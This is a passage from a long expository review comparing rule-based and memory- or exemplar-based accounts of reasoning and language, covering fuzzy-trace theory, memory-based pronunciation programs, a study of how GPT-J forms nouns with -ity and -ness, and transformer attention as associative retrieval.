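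In a second experiment, 186 students either had to answer within 1.5 seconds or wait nine seconds before answering. Hayes and Heit concluded that overall similarity was enough to explain the fast answers, but their own figures cast doubt on this. The fitted model predicts that students answering quickly about the breast-milk enzyme would say "yes" for 49% of the aquatic non-mammals and none of the land mammals. They said yes for 15% of the aquatic non-mammals and 31% of the land mammals, so they seem to have picked out the mammals even under time pressure.

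### Reasoning that does not follow memory

If people reasoned by recalling the relevant facts, they should reason worse after forgetting them. The psychologists Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna argued in *Explaining "Memory Free" Reasoning* (1992) that studies of children's logical, mathematical and practical inferences had refuted this prediction. Suppose a child learns that a red stick is longer than a blue one and the blue one longer than a green one, and then infers that the red stick is longer than the green. If children who have forgotten the two facts get this right as often as children who remember them, reasoning accuracy is independent of memory for the premises.

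Brainerd and Reyna's explanation, fuzzy-trace theory, is that people store both the exact details of an experience and its gist, and reason mostly from the gist. The child may have forgotten each comparison but remembered that the sticks get shorter from red to green. Brainerd and Reyna also identify when accurate reasoning does depend on accurate memory.

Brainerd and Reyna's finding counts against the idea that people reason by retrieving the premises intact. It does not refute every memory-based account, because people also remember gists, and MINERVA 2 produces a gist at recall from traces that have lost most of their details. Hayes and Heit's correlations do not contradict the finding, because they compare pictures, averaged over people, while Brainerd and Reyna test whether one child's memory for a particular problem predicts her answer to it.

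Deduction is harder to explain as retrieval. An argument is deductively valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. Stored cases can include a counterexample that shows an argument is invalid, but they cannot show that an argument is valid. Suppose you remember 50 mammals, some of them brown, but no platypus or echidna. Weighted recall then gives a probability of 1 to both "this animal is a mammal, so it does not lay eggs" and "this animal is a brown mammal, so it is a mammal", although only the second is valid.

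People can distinguish validity from plausibility to some extent. Hayes and colleagues describe experiments in which people judged the same arguments for one or the other. Whether an argument was valid had more effect on validity judgments, while the similarity between the animals in the premise and the conclusion had more effect on plausibility judgments. Under time pressure, people judging validity relied more on similarity and less on logic. Heit and Rotello found that a model with two kinds of information, logical correctness and fit with what people know, explained the results better than a model with one. Other researchers have defended single-process explanations, and Hayes and colleagues do not regard the question as settled.

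Memory clearly affects judgements of validity. People often accept the argument that, since no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are, some addictive things are not cigarettes. They usually reject an argument of the same form which concludes that some cigarettes are not addictive, though neither argument is valid. A 2010 analysis by Dube, Rotello and Heit found that a believable conclusion mainly makes people more willing to call an argument valid, without reducing their ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Knowledge of the world biases their answers, but this ability must come from something else.

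### Precedents all the way down

Nick Chater had earlier reached a mixed view with Ulrike Hahn, but he made a much bolder case for retrieval in his book *The Mind Is Flat* (2018). He argues that the brain improvises each thought by adapting traces of earlier thoughts and perceptions, much as a common-law court works from precedents, and that people have no hidden store of beliefs, motives and principles behind their thoughts. Part of his evidence is that people easily invent reasons. In experiments by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter secretly handed them the other one. Many then gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected.

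The reasons people invent for their choices show that they have poor access to the real causes, but those causes could still include stable knowledge. The students who guessed film takings accurately could hardly have described the distribution they were using. Chater can answer that a large store of remembered precedents would produce equally good guesses, and the work of Shi and colleagues supports this answer.

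A more serious problem for his view is deciding which similarities are relevant. Courts argue over which facts of an old case matter, and the student who hears about an enzyme in breast milk must decide whether whales and squirrels count as alike. Precedents don't settle this unless there are further precedents for choosing among them.

Deduction raises the same difficulty. Someone who learns that all blickets are wugs and that no wugs are red can conclude that no blickets are red, without having come across either. Chater could say that this person recalls arguments of the same form about familiar things. But then memory must match the form and ignore the content, and a stored form that works for any words is very hard to tell apart from a rule.

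## Pronouncing and forming English words from stored words

English spelling has patterns that cover most words and exceptions that no pattern predicts, which makes it useful for comparing rules with stored cases. Craig Stanfill and David Waltz made this comparison in *Toward memory-based reasoning* (1986). They argued that machine reasoning should rest on the recall of specific episodes, while most AI researchers then assumed that an expert program needs rules, which an engineer writes or a learning program extracts from examples. Their program, MBRtalk, used a stored dictionary to work out how to pronounce unfamiliar words.

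A year later Waltz, in *Connectionist Models*, went further and treated general knowledge as a by-product of remembered episodes. He pointed out that a system of rules can handle unusual cases only by adding more rules with longer lists of conditions, and that it fails completely on a case just outside them. A memory always has a closest match, and a poor match serves as a warning.

### How MBRtalk pronounced a word

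MBRtalk stored one record for every letter of every word in its dictionary. Each record held the letter, the four letters on each side of it, its sound and its stress. To pronounce a new word, the program made a record for each letter with the sound and stress left blank, compared this record with all the stored ones, and filled the blanks from the most similar. It ran on the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors that could make these comparisons at the same time.

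Counting mismatched letters would be a poor measure of similarity. The letter itself matters far more than a letter four places away, and some mismatches are worse than others. The letter *c* is soft before *e* and *i* but hard before *a* and *o*, so after a *c*, a mismatch between *e* and *i* should count for less than one between *e* and *o*. Stanfill and Waltz calculated both kinds of adjustment from the dictionary:

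$$D(q,x) = \sum_i \sqrt{\sum_s P_i(s \mid q_i)^2}\;\sum_s \big(P_i(s \mid q_i) - P_i(s \mid x_i)\big)^2$$

Here $q_i$ and $x_i$ are the letters that the probe and the stored record have in position $i$, and $P_i(s \mid v)$ is the share of records with letter $v$ in that position whose central letter has sound $s$. The last sum is small when the two letters tend to go with the same sounds. The square root is large when the probe's letter predicts the sound well, and equals 1 if the letter always goes with one sound and 0.5 if it goes equally often with four. Psychologists usually estimate the generalized context model's attention weights by fitting the model to people's answers, but MBRtalk computed its weights from the dictionary alone.

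NETtalk, a neural network that learned the same task, was a rival to MBRtalk. Sejnowski and Rosenberg explain in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (1987) that the network's knowledge of pronunciation is spread over many shared processing units, so it keeps no separate record of any word. Stanfill and Waltz reported that MBRtalk pronounced new words more accurately than NETtalk when both learned from the same data. Daelemans and van den Bosch report in *TreeTalk* (2001) that two other researchers then beat NETtalk with simpler memory-based programs. One of them set the weights by hand, giving the most weight to the letter being pronounced and less to letters further away.

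These comparisons show that a plain store of cases could beat a well-known early network, but much larger networks came later. NETtalk's learning also followed a power law, as people's does in Logan's experiments. NETtalk has no separate traces that race one another, so a power curve alone is weak evidence for Logan's theory.

### Pronouncing *veat*

Daelemans and van den Bosch illustrate the method with the invented word *veat*. It resembles *heat*, *seat*, *feat* and *veal*, so it should rhyme with *heat*. The stored words also include *great*, which ends in the same three letters but has a different vowel sound.

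Suppose, for example, that a mismatch adds 16 points to a word's mismatch score if it is on the letter itself, 8 if it is on a letter next to it, and then 4, 2 and 1 for letters further away. These numbers are invented, but they fall with distance as the researchers' weights did. For the *e* of *veat*, the word *heat* differs only in the letter just before, so it scores 8. *Great* has an *r* there instead of a *v*, and a *g* where *veat* has a blank, so it scores 8 + 4 = 12. In all these words except *caveat*, the *e* stands for the vowel sound and the *a* is silent.

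| Stored word | Mismatch for the *e* | Sound of its *e* | Mismatch for the *a* | Sound of its *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *veal* | 4 | "ee" | 8 | silent |
| *heat* | 8 | "ee" | 4 | silent |
| *seat* | 8 | "ee" | 4 | silent |
| *great* | 12 | "ay" | 6 | silent |
| *caveat* | 6 | "ee" | 3 | as in *cat* |

In the nearest words, the *e* is pronounced "ee", and *great* is too far away to matter. The *a* is harder because the nearest neighbour is *caveat*, which ends in the same four letters as *veat* and differs only in the two least important positions. A program that copies only the nearest case would pronounce *veat* as "vee-at". If the five nearest cases vote, *heat*, *seat*, *beat* and *neat* outvote *caveat* by four to one, and *veat* rhymes with *heat*.

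The program pronounces *great* correctly only because *great* is in the store. Without it, the nearest word would be *treat*, with a mismatch of 4, and the program would say "greet".

### Why forgetting exceptions does harm

A complete store is large and slow to search, so a programmer might want to delete some of it. Machine learning researchers generally expected that deleting exceptional cases would improve accuracy too, because such a case may be a mistake in the data or a bad guide to new cases. In the 1990s, Dutch and Belgian researchers tested this idea on language.

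van den Bosch and Daelemans, in *Do Not Forget* (1998), divided 77,565 English words into 675,745 windows of seven letters, each labelled with the sound and stress of its middle letter. Their program stored 90% of the windows. For each of the others, it copied the label of the nearest stored window. The cost of a mismatch in a given position was its information gain, which measures how much knowing the letter there reduces uncertainty about the sound. With the full store, the program got 6.42% of the letters wrong and pronounced 64.6% of whole words perfectly.

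They then deleted the most exceptional 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the cases and tested the program again. They measured how exceptional a case was in several ways. One was typicality, a case's average similarity to cases with the same sound divided by its average similarity to cases with different sounds. Letter sequences from *Czech*, *Freudian* and *bureaucrat* scored very low. Another was the number of "friendly" neighbours, which is how many cases with the same sound are closer than the nearest case with a different sound. Deleting the cases that scored lowest on either measure hurt the program's performance more than deleting the same number at random, so the exceptions were more useful than the average case.

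A third measure was prediction strength, which is how often a case has the same sound as another case when it is that case's nearest neighbour. Deleting the weakest predictors did no harm until about 5% of the stored cases were gone, because the program could never have used most of them. About 4.2% of the cases had the same seven letters as a more common case with a different label. For example, the first *a* has the same seven-letter window in *algorithm* and *algorithmic*, but it has the main stress only in *algorithm*. The program always chose the more common label, so the rarer case had no effect.

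Daelemans, van den Bosch and Zavrel found in *Forgetting Exceptions is Harmful in Language Learning* (1999) that deleting even 1% of the weakest predictors made pronunciation worse. The disagreement with the 1998 study may come from how the two studies scored cases. In the 1998 study, a case could count as its own neighbour, so an isolated exception still predicted itself and only unusable cases scored zero. In the 1999 study, a case had to predict others, so a useful exception could score zero and be deleted.

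This later study also covered choosing a word's part of speech, marking where noun phrases begin and end, and deciding what a phrase modifies. For example, "with a fork" goes with the verb in "eats pizza with a fork", but "with anchovies" goes with the noun. Daelemans and colleagues compared full memory with two decision trees, which classify a case by testing its features one after another. C5.0 normally removes branches that rest on very few cases. IGTree keeps the exceptions but discards any feature it does not need to tell the training cases apart.

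| Task | Full memory | IGTree | C5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and stress of a letter | 93.45% | 93.09% | 92.48% |
| What a phrase modifies | 83.48% | 78.28% | 80.89% |
| Part of speech | 97.94% | 97.75% | 97.97% |
| Noun phrase boundaries | 98.07% | 97.28% | ran out of computer memory |

Full memory had a clear advantage on phrases and a small one on pronunciation, while C5.0 was very slightly better on parts of speech. When the researchers stopped C5.0, a decision-tree program, from discarding rare cases, its accuracy on pronunciation rose from 92.48% to 93.34%, nearly the level of full memory.

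Exceptions matter because they can recur in related words. Suppose *great* is the only word of its family in the store and the program has to pronounce *greatness*. With the costs used for *veat*, the *e* of *great* has a mismatch of only 3, so the program gets the vowel right. If someone has deleted *great* as an oddity, the nearest words are those like *treatment*, with a mismatch of 6, and the program pronounces the word "greetness". Busser, Daelemans and van den Bosch (1999), in *Machine Learning of Word Pronunciation*, made this point about odd spellings in general, including those of loan words. A program that discards noise cannot reliably tell which oddities are errors.

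The data fit this explanation. In the pronunciation task, 35.8% of the cases had no friendly neighbour and 59.9% had five or fewer, which means much of the useful information was in small clusters. Accuracy also fell as the distance to the nearest stored case grew, which supports Waltz's claim that a memory-based system can detect when its answers are likely to be unreliable. Every deletion forces some probes to rely on a more distant case. Decision trees have a similar problem, because a tree that has followed one branch can't use a closer case on another. Of the letters that IGTree got wrong and full memory got right, 69% had a closer neighbour that the tree did not use.

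Voting did not help either, despite what happens with *veat*. Accuracy on pronunciation fell from 93.45% with one neighbour to 92.30% with five, because ordinary words outvoted the one relevant exception. However, each neighbour had an equal vote in this test. A steeper form of soft retrieval, such as cubing similarity as MINERVA 2 does, would give the closest case most of the influence and might avoid the problem.

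The researchers left open whether other kinds of data have as many pockets of exceptions as language does. Busser and colleagues trained two neural networks, and both did worse than full memory. But the larger network did better than the smaller one, so a still larger one might have matched full memory.

On the computers of the time, the program that kept everything in memory took 2,391 seconds to pronounce the test letters, while IGTree took nine. Daelemans and van den Bosch therefore used trees to compress the dictionary, storing each letter with just enough of its surrounding letters to determine its sound. A *v* before an *o* needs only that one neighbouring letter, so its entry works like a general rule. The *i* in *president* needs the letters *es* before it and *den* after it to distinguish it from the *i* in *preside*, so its entry is close to a memory of one word. Most entries lie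 somewhere between the two, with no clear boundary between rules and memories.

### Rules for regular words and memory for the rest

In a more traditional design, an engineer writes rules for the regular words and lists the exceptions separately. Anapron combined rules with stored cases because adding cases is much easier than tuning the rules to fit every exception. Golding and Rosenbloom (1993) tested it on people's names in *A Comparison of Anapron with Seven Other Name-Pronunciation Systems*. The program started with the pronunciation given by the rules, then looked for a stored name that suggested a different one. It followed the stored name only if that name was similar enough to the one being pronounced and the pattern they shared held for other stored names.

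The linguist Alan Prince and the psychologist Steven Pinker proposed a similar theory of how people form words. In their theory, people produce regular forms such as *walked* with a rule that adds *-ed* to any verb, and recall irregular forms such as *sang* from a memory that also works by analogy. They were replying to David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who had trained a small neural network on past tenses in 1986. The network learned both regular and irregular verbs with a single set of connections, and Rumelhart and McClelland offered this as evidence that behaviour can follow a rule without any representation of the rule.

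Judgements of invented verbs gave the two-part theory some of its best support. Sandeep Prasada and Pinker found in 1993 that people accept an irregular past tense more readily when the verb resembles existing irregular ones, so *splung* sounds plausible for *spling*. Acceptance of the regular ending did not seem to depend on such resemblance, as the theory would predict if one rule covers every verb. In 2003, however, Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes found that people also prefer regular endings more strongly for some sounds than for others. They explained this with a program that learns many rules of varying scope and reliability. Its predictions matched people's judgements better than those of a purely analogical model, a version of the generalized context model, so the past tense did not clearly support memory-based theories.

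The history of English verbs is less help in choosing between the theories, because both can explain it. Common verbs such as *say*, *take* and *come* have kept their irregular past tenses, while rarer ones such as *writhe* and *flay* have become regular. On an exemplar theory, the many regular neighbours of the rarer verbs could have overwhelmed weak memories of the old forms. On the two-part theory, speakers could have applied the rule when they failed to remember those forms.

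### How a language model makes nouns from adjectives

Most studies of whether language models follow rules have looked at very regular patterns, such as subject-verb agreement, where a rule and an analogy give the same answers. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) therefore examines a pattern that varies, the use of *-ity* or *-ness* to turn English adjectives into nouns. Adjectives in *-able* nearly always take *-ity* (*availability*) and those in *-ish* take *-ness* (*selfishness*), but those in *-ive* and *-ous* can take either.

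The researchers studied GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, because its training text is public. A computer program invented 50 adjectives for each of the four endings, such as *tegornable*, *friquish*, *cormasive* and *momogorous*. Neither the adjectives nor the two nouns that each could form appeared in the training text. For each adjective, the researchers compared the probabilities that GPT-J gave to the two nouns, and repeated this with 12 differently worded prompts.

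They then fitted two psychological models to the real adjectives and nouns in GPT-J's training text. One was the rule model that Albright and Hayes had used. It compares pairs of words, merges what they share into increasingly general rules, and applies the most reliable rule that fits a new word. The other was the generalized context model, with the adjectives that take *-ity* and those that take *-ness* as its two categories.

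Each model came in two versions. One counted word types, so every distinct word counted once, however common it was. The other counted word tokens, so a word that occurred 1,000 times counted 1,000 times. In the generalized context model's formula, the frequency $N_i$ is 1 in the first version and the word's actual count in the second.

For *-able* and *-ish*, all four versions made the same predictions, so the comparison could not distinguish between them. They matched GPT-J's choices 89.3% and 99.7% of the time, respectively. The table shows how often the choices matched for the two variable endings, and includes a comparison with 22 native English speakers who judged the same invented words.

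| Choices to predict | Ending | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Exemplars, types | Exemplars, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J's | *-ive* | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| GPT-J's | *-ous* | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |
| People's | *-ive* | 72% | 68% | 76% | 70% |
| People's | *-ous* | 56% | 52% | 64% | 52% |

The exemplar model that counts tokens came closest to GPT-J on both endings. For *-ous* it was significantly better than the other three models. For *-ive* it was significantly better than the two that count types, but not than the rule model that counts tokens. Since there are only two nouns to choose from, a match of about 70% leaves a lot of GPT-J's behaviour unexplained. Both psychological models use only the form of a word, whereas GPT-J can also respond to similarities in meaning.

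The models predict different nouns for the invented adjective *pepulative*. Both versions of the rule model give *pepulativity*, because the most reliable rule that fits the adjective adds *-ity* to *-tive*. Real adjectives ending in *-lative* form 88 nouns in *-ity* and 27 in *-ness*, so the exemplar model that counts types also gives *pepulativity*. But one of the closest neighbours is *manipulative*, and the training text contains *manipulativeness* 1,544 times and *manipulativity* only 26 times. The exemplar model that counts tokens therefore gives *pepulativeness*, which GPT-J also favoured.

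### Does frequency rule out a rule?

GPT-J might still follow a rule for regular endings and use analogy for variable ones, as the two-part theory would suggest. To test this, Hofmann and colleagues looked at real adjectives for which only one noun appears in the training text. They measured how much more probable GPT-J made that noun than the missing alternative. The gap was larger for nouns that occurred more than 100 times than for nouns that occurred ten times or fewer, whereas a rule would treat common and rare nouns alike. This was true with every prompt and for all ten endings tested, including the most regular ones, such as *-less*.

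The effect of frequency was smallest for the regular endings and grew as competition between *-ity* and *-ness* increased. The researchers attribute this to analogy. A rare noun has a weak record of its own, so similar words influence it more, and with a variable ending some of those words take *-ity* and others *-ness*. The researchers conclude that GPT-J doesn't use a rule for any of the ten endings.

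The frequency test doesn't fully support that conclusion. It shows that GPT-J has stored information about individual regular nouns, which contradicts the claim that regular forms are never stored. But GPT-J could still use a rule for new words. Pinker and Michael Ullman argued in 2002 that their theory allows for both in people, because under it regular forms can be stored but need not be. The main evidence against a rule for invented regular words is that, with one of the 12 prompts, GPT-J favoured *turgeishity* and *prienishity*, which no rule for *-ish* would produce.

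The study is also limited because it compares only outputs. The exemplar model stores a list of words and GPT-J stores only weights, so similar answers don't show that similar operations produce them. The results do fit those of Dasgupta and colleagues, who found that the neural networks they tested also relied heavily on similarity to training cases.

### Counting words or counting occurrences

People's choices matched the exemplar model best when it counted each word once rather than counting every occurrence. The advantage was three words out of 50 for *-ive* and six for *-ous*, which is weak evidence, but earlier research on how people extend word patterns had reached the same conclusion. People's choices seem to depend on how many different words follow a pattern, while GPT-J's depend on how often those words appeared in its training data.

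GPT-J's own choices matched people's only 63.2% of the time for *-ive* and 50.3% for *-ous*, worse than any of the simple models. GPT-4, a larger and later model, matched people even less often, at 44% and 40%. The researchers could not see GPT-4's probabilities, so they asked it directly which noun it preferred, and this difference in method may account for part of the drop. Both models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models form words.

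A separate comparison supports the idea that GPT-J makes less use of the parts of words than people do. People rate a rare word such as *precancellation* as more familiar than its frequency would suggest, because they recognise its parts. Hofmann and colleagues took 2,835 rare words, 1,005 of which divide into a simpler word plus a prefix or suffix. People rated the divisible words as significantly more familiar than the others. GPT-J gave the divisible words significantly lower probabilities, in line with their slightly lower frequency in its training text.

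Two theories of human cognition, MINERVA 2 and Logan's, store a new trace at every encounter, so the simplest version of either would count tokens, as GPT-J does. To count each word only once, a theory would have to treat every hearing of it as the same thing, which is the kind of hidden abstraction McClelland and Rumelhart objected to.

### Do children store any abstractions?

This difficulty applies directly to Ambridge's claim that children store no linguistic abstractions. He supported the claim partly with words like those in the past-tense debate. The past tense of *net* is *netted* and that of *bet* is *bet*, but the past tense of *set* is not *setted*, and that of *jet* is not *jet*. Ambridge argued that no rule or prototype correctly separates the two kinds of verbs, and that a child who compares each verb with remembered ones does not need to separate them. He made similar arguments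 about word meanings, sentence patterns and speech sounds.

Kathryn Schuler, Jordan Kodner and Spencer Caplan replied that successful exemplar models of separate phenomena do not amount to a single model of them all, and that Ambridge had not described such a model. The exemplar model in the *-ity* study, for example, starts with a list of adjectives, each already paired with its noun and sorted by its ending. A child who hears only sentences would first have to find the words, their parts and the relations between them.

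McClelland objected that exemplar models depend on features that a theorist chooses, whereas deep neural networks learn their own and, he thought, had done much better with language. Kyle Mahowald, George Kachergis and Michael Frank asked whether such networks count as exemplar models. If they do, Ambridge's theory rules out very little, because networks compress what they learn and form abstractions. Otherwise, he has to explain why true exemplar models cannot compete with them.

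Ambridge's revised view, that people keep examples and also re-represent them at several levels of abstraction, meets most of these objections. It also fits the evidence that people count types, as long as one of those levels is the word. But it gives up the claim that made the original theory distinctive. A supporter of rules can now ask how a sufficiently abstract re-representation of many *-ed* verbs differs from the rule "add *-ed*". One possible test is whether speakers add *-ed* as readily to a verb unlike any they have heard as to one that sounds familiar.

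## Attention in language models as retrieval

The comparison of GPT-J with psychological models covered only its outputs, but one operation inside the network, called attention, looks like recall. GPT-J is a transformer, like almost all large language models, and transformers depend on attention. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) defined attention as matching a query against a set of keys and returning a weighted sum of the values paired with those keys.

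### Queries, keys and values

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets the vector at one position take in information from other positions. For example, to predict the word that follows "Lisa lives in Oslo and Tom lives in Rome. Lisa flew home to", the model needs information from *Oslo*, nine words before the final *to*.

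The model multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of learned weights, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. The query at *to* might represent "a city linked with Lisa". If the key at *Oslo* represents something similar, the two match, and the value at *Oslo* is the information that passes to *to*. The match score is the dot product of query and key: multiply their corresponding entries and add up the results. The model divides each score by the square root of the number of entries, $d$, and then applies the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

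$$w_i = \frac{e^{\,q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{\,q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i w_i\, v_i$$

Here $q$ is the query, and $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of token $i$. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division, and values of 10, 20 and 40.

| Token | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 10 | 6.65 |
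| Second | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 20 | 4.89 |
| Third | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 40 | 3.60 |

The output is about 15.1. Values in a real model are vectors, and the model averages each of their entries in the same way.

This is soft retrieval, and scaling up the scores brings it closer to hard retrieval. If the scores triple to 6, 3 and 0, the first token's weight rises to 0.95 and the output is about 10.5, close to the 10 that hard retrieval would return. If all three scores are 0, the output is the plain average, 23.3. Training can move attention towards either extreme by increasing or decreasing the magnitudes of the query and key vectors.

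Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a query or key, keeps retrieval from concentrating on one token too early in training. If the entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of a query and a key has variance $d$, so with 64 entries a typical score is around 8 in size. Without this division, softmax would put almost all the weight on one token, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this makes the gradients too small for training to work well.

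The original transformer ran eight attention operations, called heads, side by side in each layer. Each head has its own matrices, so different heads can match tokens on different properties. When a model writes text, it blocks attention to later positions by giving them a score of minus infinity. After attention, a feed-forward layer processes each position separately.

### How close this is to an exemplar model

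If the values are 1 for members of category A and 0 for everything else, the attention formula is the choice rule of the context model, with the exponential of the match score as the similarity. When the query and keys all have length 1, the squared distance between the query and a key is $2 - 2\,q \cdot k$, so ranking keys by dot product is the same as ranking them by closeness. The weights are then the same as those of an exemplar model in which similarity falls exponentially with squared distance. The generalized context model uses distance instead of squared distance, which gives distant items somewhat more influence.

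Keys and queries in trained transformers generally vary in length, so the key closest to a query does not always get the highest score. A query of (1, 0) scores 1 against an identical key and 3 against a key of (3, 0). Algebraically, a key's length acts as an extra weight on it, much as the number of times an exemplar appeared does in the generalized context model.

Attention also differs from psychological models of recall in that its weights do not show how well the best key matches the query. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of –8, –9 and –10 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. In MINERVA 2, the strength of the echo distinguishes a good match from a poor one.

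A more basic difference is that a stored exemplar is a record of one past case, while the key at *Oslo* is computed from a vector that earlier layers have already changed. If the query at *to* matches "a city linked with Lisa", some earlier operation must have linked Oslo with Lisa and added that information to the vector. Describing the last step as retrieval does not explain how that earlier operation works.

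Like exemplar models, transformers keep their keys separate until recall. Linear attention, a simpler design, leaves out the softmax, so a model can add every key-value pair into one fixed-size table and discard the pairs, much as McClelland and Rumelhart's network merges traces at storage. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) explains mathematically why the softmax version recalls more accurately and holds more. *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026) analyses similar compressed tables and traces part of their error to overlap between stored keys, which remains even when the similarities are calculated exactly.

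### Hopfield networks

A second line of work connects attention with a network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. Its units take the values +1 and –1, and it stores a pattern by strengthening the connections between units that agree in that pattern. Given a damaged pattern, the units switch one after another until they settle, ideally on the stored original. Each switch lowers a quantity called energy, and the stored patterns lie at its low points. The network's weakness is its small capacity, since 100 units can hold only about 14 random patterns, even if small errors are acceptable.

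Later researchers narrowed the energy's low points. The energy sums a function $F$ of the match between the current state and each stored pattern, and Hopfield's version uses $F(x) = x^2$. With $F(x) = x^n$, capacity grows in proportion to $d^{\,n-1}$, where $d$ is the number of units. This energy weights each stored pattern by its match raised to the power $n-1$, so the cube in MINERVA 2 corresponds to $n = 4$.

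Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, used an exponential and let the units take any value, not just +1 and –1. The update that lowers their energy is

$$\xi^{\text{new}} = \sum_i p_i\, x_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{\beta\, x_i \cdot \xi}}{\sum_j e^{\beta\, x_j \cdot \xi}}$$

where $\xi$ is the current state, the $x_i$ are the stored patterns, and $\beta$ sets how sharp recall is. If $\xi$ is the query, the patterns are the keys and $\beta$ is $1/\sqrt{d}$, this is attention with the keys doubling as values. A further matrix turns the result into a mixture of separate values. Tripling the scores in the worked example is the same as tripling $\beta$.

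Ramsauer and colleagues proved that such a network can store a number of random patterns that grows exponentially with the dimension $d$. For one setting they discuss, $\beta = 1$ and a failure probability of 0.001, their bound guarantees only seven patterns in 20 dimensions but about 45 billion in 100. But this setting makes recall extremely sharp, since each pattern in 100 dimensions scores 891 with itself. In a transformer with 100-entry keys, random entries of about 1 in size and the usual scaling, an exact copy of the query would score about 10, and roughly 13,000 unrelated keys would together outweigh it.

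Real attention heads also often average over stored patterns instead of recalling a single one. The Hopfield update can settle on one stored pattern, on the average of a group of similar patterns, or on the average of all of them. Ramsauer and colleagues report that heads in the first layers of transformers mostly average over all the patterns and that heads in higher layers average over subsets. An average over a group of similar patterns is a prototype formed at recall, as in Hintzman's simulations.

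*Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) and *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) both state the equivalence between attention and Hopfield networks only for a single head whose projection matrices leave their inputs unchanged. A Hopfield network can feed its output back in as the next state because the output is a cleaned-up version of the same pattern. A transformer head mixes values that may not resemble the keys, and the next layer applies different matrices. The proof that repeated updates converge therefore does not apply to a stack of transformer layers.

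### Poggio's thesis

In *Associative Memory as the Core of Intelligence in Technology and Evolution* (2026), the MIT theorist Tomaso Poggio argues that all intelligence developed from associative memory, the ability to link one pattern to another and later retrieve the second from the first. His account of evolution begins with reflexes in which a single synapse links a stimulus to a movement. Later, experience can change these links, and brains come to stack many of them and tune the whole stack. Language, planning and symbolic reasoning can then emerge. Poggio sees the transformer as the latest product of the same idea.

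His mathematical case relies on the fact that attention matches distance-based similarity when queries and keys have length 1. He also describes the feed-forward layer as a memory whose keys and values are fixed in the weights by training. As a test of this, he cites an image-recognition network that replaces both parts of the transformer with distance-based units. It classified 75.1% of images correctly on a test with ten kinds of object, against 75.6% for a standard transformer of comparable size. On two harder tests, it scored 48.3% against 49.9% and 31.1% against 32.0%.

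The mathematics supports the claim about a single head, but it supports the claim about feed-forward layers only loosely. In the original transformer, each feed-forward unit computes a match score, sets it to zero if it is negative, and multiplies its value by the result. The weights need not add up to 1, so a unit with a score of 5 and a value of 10 contributes 50, which no average of stored values could do. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* also treats this layer as a memory, but with a different measure of similarity. The image tests show that distance-based units can replace the usual ones in small networks with little loss in performance, but not that the two do the same thing.

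The mathematics that describes attention as retrieval does not show that a whole language model works by retrieval. A NAND gate, a basic component of computer chips, is a lookup table with four rows, and engineers can build any digital circuit from such gates. It does not follow that a computer calculates a square root by remembering it. If any deep enough stack of memories counts as associative memory, the thesis is compatible with any kind of reasoning and leaves open how much of that reasoning is recall.

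Poggio (2021), in *From Associative Memories to Powerful Machines*, described deep networks as approximate lookup tables that were not powerful enough for language or logic, and suggested that recurrence and hidden states could turn them into computing machines. The 2026 memo also treats networks as lookup tables, but attributes their power to stacking and tuning the tables. In both accounts, one lookup is not enough. Poggio calls the evolutionary story speculative.

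### Three places a language model can look

A language model can draw on three stores of information, which *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li et al., 2025) compares with kinds of human memory. The first is the context, which the model reads through attention. New information enters the context immediately but disappears when the conversation ends. Some models accept a million tokens or more, but processing that many takes a lot of computation, and models tend to make poor use of the middle of a long context.

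The weights are the second store. They hold knowledge as probabilities rather than records, so a model can produce a fluent but false statement when it lacks a fact. Updating them requires more training. The third store is a database outside the network. An operator can correct it, add to it and trace an answer back to its source, but searching it slows responses and can return irrelevant results.

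Of the three, only the database keeps exemplars in the strict sense, and one early design used them very directly. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, ran a trained language model over a body of text and saved one entry for every token. The key was the vector the model had formed from the preceding text, and the value was the token that came next. To predict a new token, their system forms the vector for the current text, finds the 1,024 nearest keys, and lets their tokens vote:

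$$p_{\text{near}}(y \mid x) \propto \sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}} \mathbb{1}[y_i = y]\; e^{-\lVert k_i - f(x)\rVert^2}, \qquad p(y \mid x) = \lambda\, p_{\text{near}}(y \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the vector for text $x$, $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of neighbours, and $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the language model's own prediction. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[y_i = y]$ is 1 for neighbours followed by the token $y$ and 0 for the rest. The first formula is an exemplar model whose categories are the possible next tokens. It gives zero probability to any token that follows none of the neighbours, which is one reason to mix it with the language model's prediction.

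One test passage about a touring New Zealand rugby team ended with "made a significant impact on the", and the correct next word was *development*. The language model gave this word a probability of 0.124. The nearest neighbour was a training sentence about the same team's captain, in which *development* followed "lasting impact on the", and the neighbours together gave the word 0.998. With $\lambda$ at 0.25, which worked best on this text collection, the mixture gives 0.34.

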